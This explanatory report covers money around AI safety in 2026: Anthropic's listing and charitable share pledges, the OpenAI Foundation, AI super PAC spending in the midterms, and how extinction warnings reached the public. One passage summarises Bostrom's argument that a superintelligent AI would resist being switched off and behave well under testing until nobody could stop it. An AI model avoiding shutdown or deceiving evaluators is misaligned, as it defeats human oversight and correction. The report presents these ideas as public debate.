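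Manifund estimates that $250 million of the $1 billion may go to AI safety. The foundation has hired one of Berger's colleagues to lead its work on using AI against disease.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* questions the foundation's independence because all but one of its board members also sit on the company's board, and because OpenAI sent subpoenas to nonprofit critics during litigation over the restructuring. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition monitoring OpenAI, asked whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". A safety group that takes the foundation's money would have reason to worry about publishing something that damages OpenAI.

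### Anthropic's listing and its pledges

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The company, its staff and its founders have promised shares to charity. The table values these promises at the listing price. The first three rows scale down a TechCrunch estimate made when the shares traded at about $95.

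| Source of shares | Value at $83 a share | How firm the promise is | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | Anthropic has transferred the shares to a company that it owns | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges | $20bn | Outside estimate | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of those pledges | $46bn | Depends on the estimate above | Mostly from spring 2027 |
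| Founders' pledges | $112bn | Voluntary and revocable | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Sum | $248bn | | |

These shares are about 17% of the company at that valuation, slightly less than the "roughly a fifth" that Anthropic gives, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026).

The Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of Anthropic's shares. The board may add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price, so the first increase could come at $124.50 a share. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as possible uses, with help for workers affected by AI as an example. It rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

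Anthropic set the fund up as a limited liability company, which can switch easily between kinds of giving. Unlike a foundation, the company has no minimum payout and doesn't have to publish tax returns. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities, but it will decide how much to disclose.

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme. The company gives three shares for every share that longer-serving staff pledge and one for every share that newer staff pledge. TechCrunch estimates the pledges at $23 billion and the matching shares at $53 billion. If those figures are right, longer-serving staff made about two-thirds of the pledges by value. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match, because each new share reduces their portion of the company.

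The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. The seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares and have promised 80% of them to philanthropy. Anthropic told investors that the pledges were "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with timing and recipients undecided. The founders can also give away shares without losing voting control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share gives them a combined 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still help decide how to cast those votes. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can appoint a majority of the board.

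Few of the shares can be sold yet. Lock-ups, which are agreements not to sell for a time after a listing, bind most holders for up to 180 days and the founders for up to 365. Both periods could end earlier, after Anthropic publishes certain quarterly results. The shares' value also changes daily. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. On the first day of trading, TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the staff pledges and the match were worth $156 billion in total. Two trading days later, that total would have fallen by $12 billion, more than six times what Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in all of 2026.

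### Forecasts of $37 billion to $40 billion a year

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, published a widely read forecast of AI philanthropy. She estimated the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion. She assumed that the owners would spend 10% of this a year, which gives $37 billion a year. Berger's figure of about $40 billion comes from applying the same method to $400 billion of assets, so it adds little independent support.

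The listing supports the first part of the calculation. Anthropic's $248 billion and the OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion total $378 billion. This is close to the forecast partly by luck, because Anthropic announced its $70 billion fund five months after the forecast was made.

The assumption about spending is much weaker. In a public discussion, Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich offered very different rates for comparison.

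| Share spent each year | Giving from $370bn | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $5.6bn | Top of the range that Reich gives for wealthy donors |
| 5% | $18.5bn | Usual payout of private foundations |
| 10% | $37bn | Ransohoff's assumption |
| 20% | $74bn | Berger's impression of the average for donor-advised funds |

The lowest rate is not strictly comparable with Ransohoff's 10%, because it describes what rich people give out of all their wealth, while the 10% applies to money already meant for charity. The highest rate is an average, and Reich pointed out that sponsors of donor-advised funds don't show what each account pays out. A few people who empty their accounts quickly could hide many who leave the money invested for decades. Wealth advisers are marketing these accounts to Anthropic's staff.

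AI donors will probably spend faster than earlier donors did. Many think AI will transform the world within a decade or two, so money spent later could come too late to prevent a catastrophe or matter less in a world of abundance. But spending well at this speed is difficult. Berger compared $40 billion a year to setting up about five Gates Foundations, and thought the range of possible outcomes was much wider than a single figure suggests. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who sees unusual urgency among people with AI wealth but finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

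Very little of the promised money is earmarked for AI risk. Anthropic does its safety research in-house and has not promised that the Public Benefit Fund will pay for safety research elsewhere. Its other charitable commitments include $200 million with the Gates Foundation, $200 million for work on AI and jobs, $150 million for placing early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its political donations are separate. Amodei presented the founders' pledge mainly as a response to extreme concentrations of wealth, and at least one founder plans to donate to a savings programme for American children. Charities working on poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for gifts from Anthropic's staff.

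Even a small share would change the field. Five per cent of $37 billion is $1.85 billion, the same as Manifund's estimate for all AI safety funders in 2026. Many of the new donors have ties to effective altruism, and Berger expects historically large increases in AI safety funding. Reich thinks donors who want to spend effectively and quickly without hiring a big staff will need intermediaries such as Coefficient Giving. Berger expects new donors to follow the lead of existing organisations like his with well under half of their money.

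### Safety groups and the value of AI companies

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. If AI shares crashed, funding for this scrutiny would shrink just as the need for it grew.

Whether the need would grow depends on what caused the crash. A fall in demand for AI might also reduce the danger, as one of the people Chen consulted argued, but after a serious accident TNW's worry would be justified. Donors can reduce the problem by selling their shares soon after the lock-ups end and moving the proceeds into other assets. The Public Benefit Fund has not announced a plan to do so, and the value of its stake will follow Anthropic's share price while it keeps the shares.

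Conflict of interest is a separate problem, and diversifying doesn't completely solve it. A safety group that hopes for gifts from Anthropic's staff has a reason to go easy on Anthropic, even if the staff have already sold their shares. It could also be unfairly hard on Anthropic's rivals. Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Redwood's main funder gets most of its money from a couple who invested early in Anthropic.

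Moskovitz and Tuna had already dealt with part of the conflict. In 2025 they moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. They have not disclosed which nonprofit, so outsiders can't check who controls the shares or what the proceeds will fund. A weaker incentive also remains, because a higher share price would give the nonprofit more to spend on causes it supports. Coefficient's policy of giving shares from its own investments to the Against Malaria Foundation removes more of the conflict, because nobody deciding on AI grants controls that money afterward.

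METR takes a different precaution by not accepting payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although it has used free access and computing credits from them. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and had less of a personal stake in the rivalry between the two companies. He also argued that Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. This is a good argument for outside researchers, but donors with no ties to the companies are still needed.

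### Whether talk of extinction helps the companies

Critics on opposite sides of the debate over regulation think warnings of extinction serve AI companies' interests. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the warnings help companies avoid regulation. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and he says AI companies similarly distract politicians from discrimination and deepfakes by talking about the end of civilisation. He adds that this talk makes the companies seem like the only ones able to control their product.

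His main evidence is the order of events. In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, a broad law on AI, Musk and others signed a call to pause AI development. None of the executives who signed it paused. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules in the United States. She later pushed to weaken the act.

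The order of events doesn't show that the warnings weakened the law. The final act, adopted in 2024, added a requirement that developers of the most powerful general models assess and reduce "systemic risks". Fear of catastrophe probably helped bring this about. The Commission made its main proposal to delay and soften parts of the act in November 2025, stressing competitiveness and simpler rules. Kayser-Bril has better evidence for his claim that official documents on AI from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks. The warnings clearly changed what politicians talked about, even if they did not reduce regulation.

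David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made nearly the opposite charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Regulatory capture here means getting the government to adopt rules that large companies can afford and small competitors can't. His colleague Sriram Krishnan accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using California to make law for the whole country.

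Amodei called such claims inaccurate. He pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, placed its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but his firm owns shares in it. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, the earlier California bill, and this is better evidence than either man's assurance because large companies would be unlikely to oppose strict rules that mainly protected them.

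Regulatory capture was a more plausible explanation in May 2023, when Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models, because licences can keep new competitors out. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. OpenAI either changed its mind or found that it did not want the protection. Anthropic could still gain from rules it already follows, and a reputation for caution may help it attract staff and customers.

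When Anthropic asked investors for $81 billion, it mentioned existential risk only briefly in its filing and played down the danger, according to a close reading by Mowshowitz, a blogger who is himself worried about extinction. This is evidence against the idea that AI companies use the risk of extinction to attract investors, since Anthropic would presumably have emphasised the risk if fear sold shares. It is weaker evidence against Sacks's theory, because a company seeking favourable rules would want to frighten legislators and reassure shareholders.

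AI-risk groups reply that most of the people giving the warnings have nothing to sell. Yudkowsky was giving them long before either company existed, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. The growing pool of Anthropic money makes that reply harder to defend in public. After Anthropic announced its fund, Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, mocked the company's beliefs about charity by circulating a 2010 blog post in which Amodei compared how bad it is for an adult and for an infant to die. Regardless of what it publishes, a safety group funded by Anthropic's staff can expect similar attacks.

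## Election spending by both sides in 2025 and 2026

Super PACs devoted to AI spent about $79 million on congressional races in the 2026 midterms. Two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First, supplied roughly three-quarters of it. Leading the Future opposes strict regulation of AI, and its donors include venture capitalists and OpenAI's president. Public First wants more regulation and has donors among Anthropic's staff. Both spent most of their money in party primaries, and neither can show that it changed many results.

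### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz have given it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each that September. These four supplied nearly all of the $75.1 million that its lead committee has reported raising.

The network works in Democratic races through the super PAC Think Big and in Republican races through another, American Mission. A fourth committee, Building the Future, started advertising for supporters of data centres in mid-October 2026. The network also includes the nonprofit Build American AI.

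Citation Needed counts $37.6 million in spending by the network across 50 races. Half of it, $18.8 million, supported Republicans, and $10.6 million supported Democrats. The other $8.2 million paid for attacks on one Democrat, Alex Bores.

### Public First and Anthropic's donations

Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, set up Public First a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Stewart runs its Republican super PAC, Defending Our Values, and Carson runs its Democratic one, Jobs and Democracy. By late October 2026 the network had spent $23.3 million in 14 races, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Carson had told CNBC that the network planned to enter 50 to 60 races.

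The parent organisation is Public First Action, the nonprofit to which Anthropic has given $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that the money could not go toward elections. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, another spending count, describes the money as restricted to education and public awareness.

That condition keeps Anthropic's money out of campaigns, but a restricted gift can cover salaries and issue advertising that other donors would otherwise have paid for, leaving those donors more money for elections. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). If Public First Action kept to Anthropic's terms, that money came from other donors, whom it does not have to name.

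Anthropic's staff have also given about $3.2 million to the super PACs under their own names. Dario Amodei gave $1 million in May. Four of his colleagues gave another $2.15 million between 8 and 11 June, about two weeks before Bores's primary.

Public First campaigns more for AI regulation in general than for action against extinction. Gage places it in a faction that thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for the leading laboratories. Two of its candidates fit that description well, since Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 1047. But its advertising was broader. One advertisement quoted by ArcaMax praised Bores for a law to "hold big tech accountable", which would appeal just as much to a voter worried about chatbots and children. The donors' fears and the laws they want are reasons to call this AI-risk money, but what voters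 saw was mostly ordinary campaigning to regulate an industry.

### Meta and the smaller groups

Meta set up its own super PACs and has concentrated on state politics. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an NPR report, describes Meta's committees in Texas and California. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was putting $65 million into state races. An online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), recorded $1.9 million of spending by Meta up to 22 June. Meta may have been saving money for the autumn, but counts that rely on federal records can also miss state committees, which file with state regulators.

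Several smaller groups also spent money on the elections. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, supported Republicans friendly to AI. You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen finances, supported candidates who want regulation. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, both of which Gage calls populist, tried to defeat candidates close to the AI industry.

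Another group, Innovation Council Action, pledged around $100 million for deregulation, according to The Next Web (2026). The pledge is larger than all the spending by AI super PACs in the cycle, so adding pledges to spending would badly distort any total.

### Announced sums and federal filings

Leading the Future's announced totals are also higher than the amounts in federal filings. The group said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that in April 2026 it announced more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates. Federal filings show $80.8 million for its super PACs over the whole cycle. The six largest gifts, worth $75 million, had all arrived by mid-February, so late payments don't explain the difference. The other $59 million could be pledges that donors have not yet paid, or money held by Build American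 AI, which does not disclose its donors.

The network spent $37.6 million of the $80.8 million on races for Congress and had just over $20 million left after the election. The other $23 million or so could include salaries, consultants, state races and grants to Build American AI. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

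Press reports have put Public First Action's funds at $80 million. No public filing confirms the figure, but it is plausible, because the group said in April that it had $50 million and Anthropic gave its second $20 million in July, for a total of at least $70 million. The network's super PACs reported much less. Citation Needed lists $12.9 million in receipts and $23.3 million in spending, and the transfer of nearly $10 million from the nonprofit would account for most of the difference.

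These uncertainties also affect the largest published totals. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. Leading the Future's announced $140 million and Anthropic's $40 million add up to $180 million. If the center calculated its total this way, about $59 million of it does not appear in super PAC filings, and Anthropic's terms kept another $40 million out of elections.

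Spending is easier to check than fundraising because super PACs must report what they spend for or against each federal candidate. Totals still vary by date and coverage. An NPR report carried by KERA News (2026) cites a figure from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money. The $79 million total comes from a tracker run by Molly White, who writes Citation Needed. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) uses the same total.

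| Count | Up to | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | April 2026 | $11.7m | AI-focused super PACs |
| *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* | 22 June | $47.1m | 71 candidates in 26 states |
| OpenSecrets | August | $43.3m | Races for Congress |
| Transformer, quoted by Gage | 6 November | $72.3m | AI-focused super PACs |
| White's tracker | Election | $79m | 68 House and Senate seats |

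By Transformer's count, groups it calls "pro-safety" overtook groups it calls "pro-innovation" in spending during the year. In April, it had counted $3.56 million from pro-safety groups and $8.15 million from pro-innovation groups. By November, the totals were $44.4 million and $27.9 million. However, the pro-safety total includes the populists, and the pro-innovation total is almost $10 million below Citation Needed's figure for Leading the Future alone. On Citation Needed's figures, Leading the Future outspent the Public First network by $37.6 million to $23.3 million, though the Public First count stops before the last days of the campaign. So AI-risk donors and their allies may well have outspent the industry, but Public First on its own probably did not.

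### New York's 12th District

Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, ran in 2026 for an open U.S. House seat in Manhattan, in a district so Democratic that the primary in effect decides the election. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). He finished second in the 23 June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

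Two billionaire investors had largely financed the network attacking Bores, but its attacks pointed out that technology billionaires had supported him. These included Sam Bankman-Fried, whose super PAC spent $100,000 on Bores's first Assembly race in 2022. In one attack, the network asked whether that was who should be shaping "AI safety for our kids". The attacks did not defend AI or object to regulation, presumably because the network's consultants thought that criticising Bores for his billionaire supporters would work better with Manhattan Democrats than defending light regulation.

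Published totals for the race range from about $21 million to $27 million, mainly because some cover only the two networks and others include their allies. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) counts three super PACs that supported Bores. At least one super PAC outside the Public First network backed him, with money from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Total |
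|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | not given | not given | $21.3m |
| Citation Needed | $8.2m | $13.2m | $21.4m |
| Stan | over $8.1m | about $15m | about $23m |
| Chenoweth | $8m | nearly $19m | about $27m |

Fortune (2026) also reports $27 million in spending, which it attributes to two AI companies. This is imprecise because Leading the Future's main donors gave personally and Anthropic's corporate gift could not be spent on elections.

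The result is poor evidence that either side's advertising worked. Spending for Bores was between 1.6 and 2.3 times the spending against him, and he lost. But the attacks may not have caused his loss, since Lasher was a strong opponent who had once worked for the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler. Nobody can tell from one race how Bores would have done without the spending of $21 million or more.

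Neither network gained much in policy terms. Leading the Future had defeated one supporter of strict AI rules, but the winner, Lasher, was another. He said on election night that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", saying it had shown how much money the AI safety side could raise. Bores said that the spending had drawn attention to AI. That may be true, but the attention was expensive, and his supporters had been trying to win him a seat.

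### What the advertisements said

AI was unusually prominent in the New York race. Fortune (2026) reported in March that AI and cryptocurrency groups' television advertisements and fliers in Illinois mentioned those industries only occasionally. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement from an AI super PAC that never mentioned AI. A voter in a Republican primary might see a candidate praised for supporting Trump without knowing that the sponsor cared about data centres or state laws.

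One exception was Alliance for a Better Future, which promoted AI directly in Kansas and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it for their own benefit. The group spent only $81,000 supporting Senator Roger Marshall, who lost.

Super PACs choose subjects that will help their candidate, so they have good reason to leave out an unpopular industry. Most of the $79 million therefore should not count as spending to persuade the public about AI. The donors were trying to elect friendly politicians and make unfriendly ones nervous, which an advertisement about immigration can also do.

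### Primaries and safe seats

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to Sledge, and 42% of that went to the race for Bores's seat. Money is more likely to matter in a primary than in a general election. Fewer people vote, they often don't know the candidates, and they can't choose by party because all the candidates belong to the same one.

In Texas, for example, American Mission spent about $747,000 on Chris Gober, nearly half of all advertising for him in a crowded Republican primary, and about $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann. Both won their nominations. Such spending could well make a difference, though a candidate who attracts it may already have been doing well.

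Of the election results Public First takes credit for, its strongest case is the primary of Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that she led by little more than 1,000 votes after the network had spent $1.6 million on her, and Transformer later recorded her as the winner. With a margin that small, any major source of support could have been decisive.

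After the primaries, Leading the Future became much more cautious. By late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how much the public had turned against AI. That is plausible, especially since OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the groups could also have planned to avoid close races from the start. Open primaries are a cheap way to get allies into safe seats, and Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, had long backed likely winners.

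Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October, and its network still reported $34 million in cash, so it could have spent more. Stan reports that, by WIRED's count, the network spent about $10 million in total on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Outside safe seats, the network spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to Stan. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat whose advertisements called Graham "Data Center Darline". Other counts of the AI money supporting Graham range from $3.2 million to $5.2 million, probably because they stop at different dates. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) gives $4.5 million. Some of the AI money went into an earlier primary runoff, which Graham won.

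South Carolina had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998, so donors may have thought the seat was fairly safe when they started spending. Montana's 1st District was similar. Fox News described it as reliably Republican when it reported the network's support for Aaron Flint in the primary. American Mission spent $590,428 on Flint, who lost in November. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so backing Republicans in safe seats worked less well than it would have in an ordinary year.

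### Testing the claims of success

Both networks had high win rates before November. CNBC reported during the summer that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr., in Illinois, had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows why a high win rate is weak evidence that a group can decide elections. Fairshake claimed winners in 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to losing sides. A group can produce a high win rate by giving small sums to many candidates who would have won anyway, though the gifts may still be worthwhile if the winners feel grateful.

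Leading the Future's record in competitive general elections depends on which races are counted. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), written for Transformer, counts only South Carolina, which the network lost. Gage adds Montana's 1st District and North Carolina's 1st, where Laurie Buckhout lost. But *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) records the network's $509,000 for Buckhout as spending on the primary, which she won. Gage also credits the network with a win outside the safe seats, Jared Moskowitz's in Florida's 25th District. The record therefore ranges from no wins in one race to one win in four. WIRED concluded that the network had not really affected the midterms, and it would be hard to prove otherwise with so few races.

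Hashim writes that safety super PACs "won big", but their results also followed party lines. Public First's Democrats in Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania won, as did Wiener in California. Its Republicans mostly lost, including Carlos De La Cruz in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer, whom Moskowitz beat in Florida. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most of the Republicans lost, whichever network had paid for their advertising. A strong year for Democrats explains these results better than anything the networks did.

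Public First's record looks worse when measured in dollars. By late October it had spent about $10 million on candidates other than Bores, roughly two-thirds of it supporting Republicans. It later spent about $600,000 to defeat Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado. Evans lost, but he was defending a competitive seat in a very bad year for his party.

AI groups did badly in November, but they accounted for a small share of the money that cryptocurrency and AI groups spent on the losing side. White found that these groups together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. More than $64 million of the losing money was cryptocurrency spending in one Ohio Senate race. By White's race-by-race figures, AI groups spent about $7 million of the losing money, and almost $1 million of that came from Public First, which wants stricter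 rules.

Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election had records favourable to AI. It doesn't say how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records, so the finding is not good evidence that voters punished candidates for those records. Hashim, whose publication follows AI policy closely, thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

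The populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, have the most striking record. All ten candidates they targeted in the general election lost, including Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups opposed. Most of the ten were Republicans in competitive seats during a Democratic wave, so their defeats are also weak evidence that the advertising worked. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that the group was opposing Democrats too. One of them, Jimmy Gomez of California, lost his seat. A Democratic wave doesn't explain his defeat, so it is more useful evidence than the others, though a single race can't show how much the advertising contributed.

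### Whether politicians are afraid

These networks may care less about winning seats than about changing what politicians are willing to say. An observer told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the spending on Bores was meant as a message to other candidates. If the threat of an $8 million attack keeps legislators quiet, Leading the Future gets good value even from races it loses. This effect is very hard to measure because legislators don't report the bills they decide not to introduce.

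The limited evidence suggests that the threat weakened during 2026. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported after the June primaries that candidates calling for AI safety rules were far from silenced. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, argued that politicians had feared Leading the Future before the Bores race but no longer did afterward. Calvin has an obvious interest in saying so, but Lasher's victory speech is consistent with his claim. Public First's spending probably also weakened the threat by showing that a candidate the industry attacks can expect money from the other side.

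Hashim expects the new Congress to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs and more likely to pass a strong AI law. Democrats' large majorities would make such a law more likely even if nobody had spent anything on AI. Leading the Future says it will return in 2028. It has more than $20 million left, over half of what it spent on congressional races this cycle.

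## How warnings about AI and extinction reached the public

The election advertisements of 2026 hardly mentioned extinction. Warnings about it got their biggest bursts of publicity from famous scientists and executives, new AI products and, in 2026, accidents. AI-risk groups did not start paying for mass publicity on a large scale until around 2025, but donors contributed to the earlier publicity by paying many of the people who drafted the letters and organised the conferences.

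### A philosopher's book and a closed conference

In July 2014 Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Yudkowsky and others had discussed its main ideas online for years. Bostrom argued that an extremely intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In his best-known example, an AI told to make paperclips converts everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. He warned that testing might not reveal the problem, because a clever enough machine would behave well until nobody could stop it.

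Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is dense, but it reached The New York Times' list of bestselling science books. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August, calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Neither man was an AI researcher, but both were so famous that newspapers around the world repeated their warnings without anyone having to pay for the coverage.

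The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and kept journalists out so that researchers could speak freely. Bostrom and Musk attended, along with AI researchers from universities and companies. Afterward, the institute published an open letter that recommended research on making AI systems do what people want and didn't mention extinction. This wording let mainstream researchers sign without endorsing Bostrom's scenario. Reporters still connected the letter with the scenario because Musk and Hawking had signed it. They also covered Musk's $10 million gift for safety research, announced a few days later.

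### The spring and autumn of 2023

For the next several years the subject drew much less attention outside the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months tens of millions of people had used it. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause is dated eight days later, so it arrived when editors already wanted stories about AI. The signatories included Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, but no leading laboratory paused. Pranksters also signed in other people's names, including that of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the institute had to tighten its checks.

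Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little, and Time published his essay saying so. At a White House briefing, a Fox News reporter read out the essay's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and the question drew laughter.

On 1 May 2023, The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work that underlies modern AI, and he said that part of him regretted that work. The coverage of his warning is a clear case of attention that advocacy funding did not produce. Reporters wanted to hear from him because of research he had done long before AI-risk donors existed.

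The Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction on 30 May. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, kept it to one sentence so that people who disagreed about policy could all sign. More than 350 people signed at first, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement cost almost nothing to produce, but donors had paid for the center's staff and office. Open Philanthropy had given the center about $5 million the year before.

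Congress also held hearings. At the first major one, on 16 May, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in his answer. In July, Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei spoke to the same subcommittee about much larger dangers. That autumn Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held a series of closed meetings on AI, one of which partly covered doomsday scenarios. Horizon fellows were advising several of the senators involved, but the senators had many other reasons to be interested in ChatGPT.

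Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of the three leading AI laboratories in May 2023, and his office's account mentioned existential threats. Two weeks later he announced a summit, which the British government paid for and held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". More than 100 civil-society groups and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit had shut out the people AI was already affecting.

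### A bestseller and a much longer list of names

Governments soon lost some of their interest. By February 2025, when France hosted a summit in the same series, the organisers had dropped "safety" from its name. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. They argue that companies train AI systems without being able to choose the goals that result, and that a superintelligence built this way would almost certainly kill everyone. The book reached The New York Times bestseller list, which doesn't publish sales figures. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, praised it. Yudkowsky and Soares both work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which relies on donations and promoted the book, so philanthropy helped pay for its publicity.

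The warnings also drew unwelcome publicity in 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home and OpenAI's Chris Lehane and other industry insiders blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". A blog in the alleged attacker's name had discussed the book, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post investigation. The book calls for an international treaty, not for violence by individuals.

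The Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the supporters. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (2026), adds five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The 2025 count in the table comes from the institute's own list of its letters.

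| Statement | Organiser | Signatures | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | more than 8,000 | Research on making AI safe and useful |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | more than 30,000 | A six-month pause |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | more than 350 at launch | Treating extinction risk as a global priority |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 134,015 by June 2026 | A prohibition on superintelligence |

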